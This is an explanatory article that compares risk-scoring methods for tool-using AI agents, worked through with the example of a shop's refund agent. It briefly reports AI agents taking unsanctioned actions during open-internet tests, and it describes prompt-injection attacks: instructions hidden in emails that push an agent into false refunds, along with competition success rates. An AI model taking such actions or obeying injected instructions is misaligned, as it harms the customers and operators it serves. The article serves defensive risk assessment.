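| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
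| Combining data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ways for data to get out | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **1.50** | **2.25** |

The Degree of Autonomy score is a useful third method to compare. This example assumes that impact is 5 throughout and autonomy is 1, 1 and 5. The tool totals are 3.5, 11 and 13.5 if long-term memory counts as a reversible change. The next table labels the tiers Low, Medium and High for all three methods because Narayanan and Nagaraj number theirs in the opposite direction from TrustX.

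| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRA | 4, Low | 16, Medium | 36, Medium |
| TrustX | 1.25, Medium | 1.50, Medium | 2.25, High |
| Degree of Autonomy | 4.4, Low | 7.4, Low | 20.4, Medium |

All three methods rank the versions in the same order but raise the tier at different points. Under CBRA, the shop would tighten its controls when it gives the agent the mail and refund tools. Under the other two, it would do so only when it removes the approvals and adds long-term memory. If the shop restored the approvals but kept the memory, TrustX would still rate the agent High, because long-term memory alone gets a 3.

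The tiers also depend on small differences in interpretation. Customers' names and addresses are personal data under EU law, so an assessor could reasonably call them regulated. All three versions would then be High under TrustX. In CBRA, an assessor might treat the payment account as a live system and score permission as 3. Version 3 would then score 54, the same as the agent that can change access policies, which the Alliance considers high risk.

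### What averages hide and products magnify

Suppose an agent scores 1 on eleven of the TrustX dimensions and 3 on the twelfth because its actions are irreversible. Its average is 1.17, the same as the code-completion tool's in the paper. Each dimension has less effect on the average when a method uses more of them.

Because CBRA multiplies its four factors, the effect of each depends on the others. Raising one factor from 1 to 3 adds 2 points to the score if the others are all 1, but 54 points if they are all 3. An average of the four factors would rise by 0.5 in both cases. Multiplying makes sense for autonomy and permission, since acting without approval matters more when the agent can reach more. But it also lets low ratings offset high ones. An agent with ratings of 3, 3, 1 and 1 scores 9, while version 2 of the support agent, with four 2s, scores 16, although both average 2.

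When four factors are each rated from 1 to 3, multiplying the ratings never reverses the order that averaging gives. It spreads the scores out and separates agents with the same average. On a five-point scale, multiplying can reverse the order. Ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3 and multiply to 25, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 average only 2.5 but multiply to 36. A company using CBRA therefore has to choose a scale before it ranks its agents.

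The Cloud Security Alliance says that because its formula multiplies ratings together, small improvements to an agent's limits can greatly reduce the total risk. Restoring the approvals and removing the long-term memory lowers the support agent's score from 36 to 16. But the ratings are ranks, so the score doesn't measure the shop's actual losses, which depend on how many false refunds the employee catches. If that employee approves nearly everything, making these changes lowers the score but hardly changes the losses. The Alliance also tells assessors to judge impact in light of the autonomy they have granted, so removing the approvals raises both the autonomy and impact ratings.

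### AgentRiskBOM

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program so that its users can check them for known flaws. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the idea to what an agent is allowed to do. Its machine-readable record covers the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approvals and logs, among other things.

Software calculates a score out of 100 from the record using six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. Governance counts as weak if, for example, powerful tools need no approval, credentials are too broad or the agent has no emergency stop. The paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't recalculate the scores.

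Dutta and Moharir tested the method on 13 open-source agents, including coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, document-search agents such as PrivateGPT, and multi-agent systems such as MetaGPT. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents whose records fit the format | 13 of 13 |
| Applicable risk categories visible in the record | 100%, against 10.5% for software lists and 20.9% for AI component lists |
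| Agents with both high autonomy and high-risk tools | 7 of 13 |
| Mean risk score | 53.5 out of 100 |
| Highest risk score | AutoGPT, 71.0 |
| Injected changes that the detector identified | 33 of 33 |

The 100% figure is weak evidence of safety because Dutta and Moharir designed both the record and the scenarios. They count a risk as visible if the record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice it. To notice an unsafe outside action, a reviewer needs fields for a tool's effects and its approvals, which their record has and a list of software packages doesn't. They describe the scenarios as a check on coverage and did not run them as attacks. Still, the result shows that a company can't tell from its software lists whether an agent may send mail without approval.

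The scores don't separate the agents very well. One agent is in the High band, none is in Low or Critical, and the other twelve share the two bands between Low and High. A second formula with different weights gave a broadly similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.73.

The rule behind the "7 of 13" figure is a clearer starting point for a reviewer. It flags an agent only if its autonomy is at least A3 and its riskiest tool is at least T4, so a high value on one can't offset a low value on the other, as it could in an average. AutoGPT, at A4 and T5, meets both thresholds and also has access to internal data. But we can't infer from these 13 agents how common the combination is elsewhere, since many of them exist to write and run code.

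To test the change detector, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each agent's record. Each change added a tool, widened permissions, removed an approval, switched off logging or changed the model's supplier. The detector found all 33 changes and correctly classified each one by type.

This shows that the detector works on changes that someone has recorded. Every change in the test altered a field that the detector reads, so the test mostly checked whether it could find differences between two records. If the payment company widens the shop's credential and nobody updates the record, the detector will miss the change. The paper also doesn't report how often harmless edits trigger the detector. The detector would be more useful if a company generated the record automatically from the running system.

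The records also showed that the agents themselves make incidents hard to investigate. Dutta and Moharir rated how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the logs and other evidence. Coding agents did best, with an average of only 34.6 out of 100, and document-search agents got 21.0.

### Using a score to set approvals

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lets a score determine whether an action the rules already permit needs extra approval or more detailed logging, but a score must not replace a fixed prohibition. For example, the shop might forbid the agent to send one customer's details to another. If the shop relied on AURA's thresholds instead, such an email could go out because its average score was 28.

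For agents that issue refunds, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on each action. The agent may act alone up to that amount, and anything above it goes to a person, however confident the model is. Someone outside the team that built the agent should set the ceiling, which should be lower for an agent that carries out its own decisions than for one that only drafts them.

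The support agent breaks this last rule because versions 2 and 3 have the same €200 limit. The shop could let version 3 pay refunds of up to €50 on its own and refer larger ones, up to €200, to an employee. The shop would still need the daily cap on all refunds combined.

A score also can't determine how much risk the shop should accept. Zheng and colleagues tie how much autonomy an agent is allowed to how much accountability its organisation will accept. If no manager is willing to take responsibility for refunds paid overnight, version 3 shouldn't pay them, even if its score is low.

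### When to score again

The same changes that call for rescoring a flaw, such as a new tool or model, call for rescoring the whole agent. Dutta and Moharir also list credentials that give wider access, fewer required approvals, and changes to a tool's description or to the rules that coordinate the agent's work. The Cloud Security Alliance adds contract renewals, which give a company a fixed date for checking its suppliers' agents.

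The shop shouldn't wait for the score to move, because each formula misses some of these changes. Here is what four of them would do to version 2 of the support agent, with every other rating unchanged:

| Change to version 2 | CBRA (now 16) | Degree of Autonomy (now 7.4) |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that edits customers' addresses | 16 | 8.4 |
| Payment credential without the €200 limit | 24 | 7.4 |
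| No approvals | 36 | 19.4 |
| New language model | 16 | 7.4 |

The CBRA score doesn't change when the new tool is added because the agent's permission level is still "targeted changes". The Degree of Autonomy score doesn't change with the wider credential because the refund tool was already in the heaviest class, though an assessor could raise the impact rating by hand. Neither formula has an input for the model, so recalculating after a model change gives the same score even if the new model is much easier to manipulate.

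A new model therefore needs new tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent as soon as its supplier changes the model, and let it resume only after it passes the new tests. They treat a change to the agent's standing instructions as a change of model. Their software would check those instructions at every run for top-tier agents, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest.

A problem in one agent can also affect others. In their simulation, the trading agent fails its test, and the system blocks the six agents that depend directly or indirectly on its output. The other ten keep running. The six blocked agents haven't changed, so their own risk scores stay the same, but their inputs are no longer reliable.

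When the shop recalculates, it should keep the individual ratings as well as the total. If it adds a payment tool and an extra approval step in the same week, the total may fall. The individual ratings would still show that the agent can now move money in a new way, and that its safety depends more on the person who approves the payments.

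## Testing whether a score predicts harm

The three formulas for whole agents rank the versions of the support agent in the same order, but that may only mean that they share the same assumptions. Four tests would show whether a score says anything about actual risk:

- Different assessors get similar results for the same agent.
- Different scoring methods put agents in a similar order.
- Agents with higher scores cause more harm in use.
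- The score changes when the risk does, for instance because the shop has switched to another language model.

Much of the evidence on the first two comes from scores for ordinary software, which researchers have studied for longer.

### Whether assessors agree

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any disagreement about that score carries over. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom scored four out of eight flaws with version 3.1. The researchers chose common types of flaw and looked closely at three questions that experienced users had called difficult. In the last column, 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

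| Question | Flaw | Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the attacker have to be? | Malicious download, Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Where does the attacker have to be? | Malicious PDF, Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Does another person have to do something? | Malicious link to a web page | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Does another person have to do something? | Malicious code stored in a web page | 58% yes | 0.02 |
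| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different band.

Participants' years of experience made no measurable difference to how well their answers matched the official guidance. Those who consulted the guidance while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. The owner of an agent awaiting approval has a similar temptation to lower its score.

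These results probably overstate how much CVSS users disagree on an average question, since Wunder and colleagues picked the troublesome ones. CVSS 4.0 also replaces the question about spreading damage with separate ratings of the damage to other systems. But it still asks whether another person has to take part, which matters for version 2 of the support agent.

Studies of people rating agents are newer and smaller. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 75 medical research skills, which are add-on packages that equip an agent for a particular job. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most, and they put only 28 of the skills in the same rank. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the experts agreed perfectly, was 0.30. The experts had no shared examples to calibrate against beforehand. If assessors differ by more than ten points, the order of two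 agents scored ten points apart may depend on who did the scoring.

Judging autonomy is also difficult. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks by how much human involvement was feasible. Their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers added reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together.

Using a language model as the assessor makes scoring more repeatable, but only to a limited extent. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how well 30 public agents were engineered, from 0 to 7 "stripes". When the models judged the same evidence twice, 27 of the 30 results were the same, but there was little room to disagree because 17 agents got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 got no definite level. When the researchers changed which files the models saw, only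 11 of 22 results stayed the same.

Other raters have done much better. Eight people reproduced most of Aviv and colleagues' severity bands for payment threats. The three researchers who inspected AutoGen applications agreed fairly well on human involvement, which they could often check by looking up a specific setting in the code. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that people agree when they can check the answer. For example, "Can the agent pay out money without a person approving that payment?" leaves much less room for opinion than "Does the agent act alone in a critical system?"

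Agreement between assessors is only a minimum requirement. Two assessors may both record version 2's approvals as effective because neither has tested whether the employee reads the requests.

### Whether methods agree

Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. A correlation of 0.73 means that an agent typically moves two or three places between the rankings. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few agents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

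The formulas agreed much less on labels such as "moderate" and "elevated". Dutta and Moharir report that both gave the same label to six of the 13 agents (46%). They conclude that the boundaries between labels need calibrating, ideally by human security reviewers, and that the score works best for sorting agents and detecting changes, not for certifying agents.

So a company could reasonably use either formula to choose the first four or five agents to review. But it couldn't justify a rule that every agent labelled "elevated" needs the board's permission, because the other formula would often send different agents to the board. To set such a boundary, the company could have reviewers decide, without seeing the scores, which of a few dozen agents need the board's attention, and then find the score that best separates those agents from the rest. Naik and colleagues also found that an agent's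 level depended on the boundaries between levels, not on the weights in the formula, so where "High" begins may matter more than whether autonomy gets 20% or 25% of the weight.

Even a perfect correlation between the scores from Dutta and Moharir's two formulas wouldn't show that the scores are right. Both formulas use the same record, so if it omits a shell or a shared password, both scores will be too low.

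Methods for scoring flaws in ordinary software disagree more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four ways of ranking 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four rankings, according to the summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*. The top 100s of four random rankings would have an average of about 0.5 flaws in common.

One defence of methods that disagree is that they measure different things. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it within 30 days. A severe flaw that nobody exploits should score high on CVSS and low on EPSS. This defence partly works for agents, since AIVSS rates a single flaw and TrustX rates a whole agent. It works less well for CBRA, TrustX and the Degree of Autonomy score, which are all meant to show how strictly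 a company should control an agent, yet raised the support agent's tier at different points.

### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many of these methods resemble a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Very different risks often end up in the same cell.

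A risk matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, because that category is wide enough to cover both "once a week" and "five times an hour". The ten-pound spill gets a worse severity rating and so a higher priority, even though the small leak adds up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much.

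A matrix performs worst when frequent problems tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox shows that it can then do worse than random choice. Suppose the shop calls a problem frequent if it happens more than 50 times a year, and costly if each case costs more than €50. A problem with both properties is rated High, one with only one is Medium, and one with neither is Low.

| Problem | Cases a year | Loss per case | Matrix | Actual loss a year |
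|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a small refund twice | 60 | €15 | Medium | €900 |
| Agent refunds the wrong order | 40 | €35 | Low | €1,400 |
| Stranger obtains a false refund | 15 | €60 | Medium | €900 |

The matrix ranks the most expensive problem last, so it gets both comparisons with that problem wrong. A coin toss would get one of them right on average. These errors occur because the middle problem falls just under both boundaries. Such errors are less common if frequency and severity are unrelated and spread evenly over their ranges, according to the account of Cox's proof on the blog Eight to Late (2009).

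Scores for agents may run into this problem often. A sensible company requires approval for agents that could do great harm and lets the others work alone, so its more autonomous agents will tend to have lower impact. CBRA multiplies coarse ratings of these two properties. Cox's proof covers frequency and severity, so it doesn't automatically apply to CBRA's four factors, but a company that uses the formula should check the agents in the middle of its ranking with particular care. If the company can estimate actual frequencies and losses, as in the table, it doesn't need the matrix.

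### Comparing scores with incidents

In software security, researchers can partly test whether a score predicts harm, because CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports that 12 of 13 exploited flaws had a CVSS score above 7, but CVSS also rated many other flaws highly. EPSS is designed to predict exploitation, yet only about 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before attackers exploited them, and 22% had no score at all.

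For agents, the closest substitutes are advisories (public notices about a flaw in a product) and collections of reported incidents. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes a survey of 53 open projects on GitHub in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists the five with the most advisories: n8n with 57, Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

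Autonomy alone does not determine the number of advisories. n8n, a platform for automating office work, has nearly four times as many as AutoGPT, although the trade site Cyber Security News describes n8n as semi-autonomous and AutoGPT as fully autonomous. Both have about 183,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, so they are about equally popular by that measure. n8n has been in development for six years and has had more than 570 releases, which gave people plenty of code to examine and time to examine it. OWASP's survey links the number of advisories to adoption and community activity as well as autonomy, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*.

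An advisory also shows that someone found a flaw and published it, which is partly a sign of good practice. An agent with no advisories may be safe, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

### The missing denominator

Incident counts have the same weakness, because they rarely come with a count of the agents in use. Suppose companies run 10,000 agents that need approval and 500 that don't, and in one year the first group has 50 incidents and the second has 10. The incident rate is 0.5% for agents with approval and 2% for those without, but a list of incidents would make approval look dangerous because five times as many involve agents that have it.

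Even the number of agents may be the wrong denominator. If each agent that acts without approval does 20 times as much work as one that needs approval, it has only a fifth as many incidents per task. The shop would want the rate per refund, because the number of refund requests stays the same whichever version it uses. A regulator worried about total harm might care more about the rate per agent.

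The large public collections can't supply these figures. In May 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, but it includes only publicly reported ones, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes. A company whose support agent pays a few false refunds has little reason to report them.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) shows how the way cases are collected can make autonomy appear to have an effect. Some of its records describe events in which an agent did harm, while others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported to the supplier. The first four columns of the table below cover 336 records in which a generative AI agent took some action.

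| Autonomy | Records | From researchers | Harm occurred | Harm occurred, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 92% | 8% | 42% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 92% | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 69% | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 44% | 54% | 45% |

The unadjusted share of records with actual harm rises steeply, from 8% to 54%. But researchers' reports, which almost never involve actual harm, make up most of the records on assistants and fewer than half of those on fully autonomous agents. The last column uses the registry's full catalogue to estimate the shares if every group had the same mix of sources, and these estimates show no steep rise.

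The adjustment doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. The adjusted figure for agents that need approval depends heavily on categories with only one or two records, and the registry warns against drawing statistical conclusions from them. The adjustment also can't supply the missing denominator, because it compares the shares of records that involve harm rather than how often agents cause it. It shows only that the steep rise in the raw figures is weak evidence for scoring autonomous agents higher.

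Incident records may be better at showing what kind of harm to expect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents. Those involving highly autonomous agents include cases where the harm reached people who had never used the agent, where nobody could undo the action, and where people stopped supervising because the system still seemed to work. These cases are good reasons to check who else version 3 of the support agent could affect and which of its actions can't be undone, however frequent incidents turn out to be.

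### Expert votes and incident records

The 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) published in August, ranks risks in software that uses language models. It is separate from the Top 10 for agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking gives a vote by practitioners a weight of 75% and incident data a weight of 25%. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

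The two sources differed most on misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or software act on. Voters placed it near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh. This risk can arise without an attacker, so an assessor who spends all their time on prompt injection may be neglecting the agent's ordinary mistakes.

Prompt injection shows the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

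OWASP's explanation is plausible, but if many incidents mean that a risk is serious and few mean that teams are defending against it well, no incident count could prove the experts wrong. A fair test would compare organisations with strong and weak defences. If OWASP is right, those with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections. The way incidents are classified may also explain part of the gap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks in its list for agents, so when a prompt injected through an email makes an agent leak customer details, a database may record the incident as a data leak.

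Excessive agency, the entry closest to tool access and autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. It covers agents with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says the vote and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

This is the best support in the incident data for assessing access and autonomy at all. It shows that excess permissions and autonomy contribute to many recorded problems. However, it doesn't show that a higher score means more incidents, because OWASP had no count of agents that had the same permissions but caused no trouble.

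### Changing only the model

Two agents with the same tools and approvals can differ a great deal in how easily an attacker can manipulate them. Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute compared agents in a public competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings with simulated tools. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

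The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per type of violation, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. A formula that doesn't account for which model is used would miss this threefold difference.

But after ten attempts, most models had failed in nearly every category. This is roughly what we would expect. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. A more resistant model therefore protects the support agent best if the shop also limits how often a stranger can try. Real attackers would probably need more attempts, since the attacks tested here had already worked at least once.

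The shop also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, because the competition showed only a limited link between capability and resistance to attacks. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but substantially different attack success rates. Attacks also carried over from one model to another, especially those that had worked on the more resistant models, so switching suppliers may not stop an attacker who already has a working message.

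All of those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition limited to instructions hidden in content that agents read. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. The link between capability and vulnerability was again weak, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable. About 3% of attempts had also succeeded in the earlier competition, but the attackers, settings and types of attack were different, so the similar rates don't show that models made no progress.

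Models also differ in how they behave when nobody attacks them. In AISI's tests with open internet access, two of the seven models took all 19 unsanctioned actions. An assessor who recorded only the agents' access would have given all seven the same score.

A practical remedy is to report the model's test results next to the score instead of adding them to the formula. The entry for the support agent might state the model's version, the test date, how many malicious emails the testers sent, and how many led to a refund request. The number of emails matters because no successes in 10,000 attempts is much stronger evidence that the agent resists the attack than no successes in ten.

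### Changing only the tools or the approvals

Measuring how much an approval or a tool contributes to the risk requires keeping the model fixed and changing one thing at a time. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. For forbidden actions, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. This suggests that a tool for reading outside text adds a lot of risk even if it can't change anything. But the competition wasn't designed to isolate that effect. Participants chose their own attacks, and one of the four categories had no results for hidden attacks.

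Anthropic's comparison of human testers with an automatic classifier came closer to isolating the effect of a check. But it covers only the check, so it doesn't show how often an agent would propose a dangerous command.

The shop can run a more complete experiment on its own agent. To separate the effects of approvals and memory, it needs four copies with the same model and tools, one for each combination. It could send each copy the same 500 malicious emails, mixed in with ordinary ones, and disconnect the real payment account. The employees who approve refunds shouldn't know which emails are tests. Suppose these are the numbers of false refunds that would have gone through:

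| | No long-term memory | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| With approvals | 5 | 8 |
| Without approvals | 50 | 80 |

Removing the approvals multiplies the false refunds by ten, with or without memory. Adding memory increases them by 60%. The difference between 5 and 8 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 50 and 80 probably isn't. With these results, the shop might keep the memory and restore the approvals. It couldn't have learned this from the AIVSS scores, in which removing the approvals counts only about twice as much as adding the memory.

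The result would apply only to the model, employees and attacks tested. An attacker who studied the shop's agent could devise attacks more effective than the test emails, and employees tested in May could perform worse when tired in December.

### What a rough score can still do

People who use CVSS know its weaknesses and mostly want to keep it. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 80% found it useful. One participant wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." Scoring an agent may be useful in the same way, because whoever fills in the ratings has to find out what each tool can do and who approves the agent's actions.

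Scoring also shows where information is missing, if the method allows "unknown" as an answer. Naik and colleagues' method left 12 of the 30 agents without a definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. It also capped an agent at two stripes if there was no evidence from actual runs, however good its documentation looked. A shop could treat untested approvals the same way. If the assessor instead fills each gap with a middle rating, readers of the score can't tell that information is missing.

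A score may change because the agent has changed or because the assessor has judged it differently. Wunder and colleagues' participants changed 43% of their severity ratings although the flaws had not changed. If version 2's score rises between March and September, the shop should first compare the recorded facts, such as the list of tools, the payment limit and the approval settings. If these are the same, the assessor has probably read a question differently.

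The strongest argument for a rough score is that reviewers have to choose which agents to review first. Suppose a company has 20 agents, four of which have serious problems, and time to review five. Choosing at random would find one of the four on average. A score that put only two of them in the top five would double that, even if it ranked most of the other agents badly.

The company may not get this benefit, because Cox showed that a coarse score can also do worse than chance. If it reviews only the agents at the top, it won't notice that the score is failing, since every problem it finds will be in a high-scoring agent. It should use some of its review time on agents picked at random from the rest of the list. If those have serious problems as often as the ones at the top, the company should stop using the score to decide the order.
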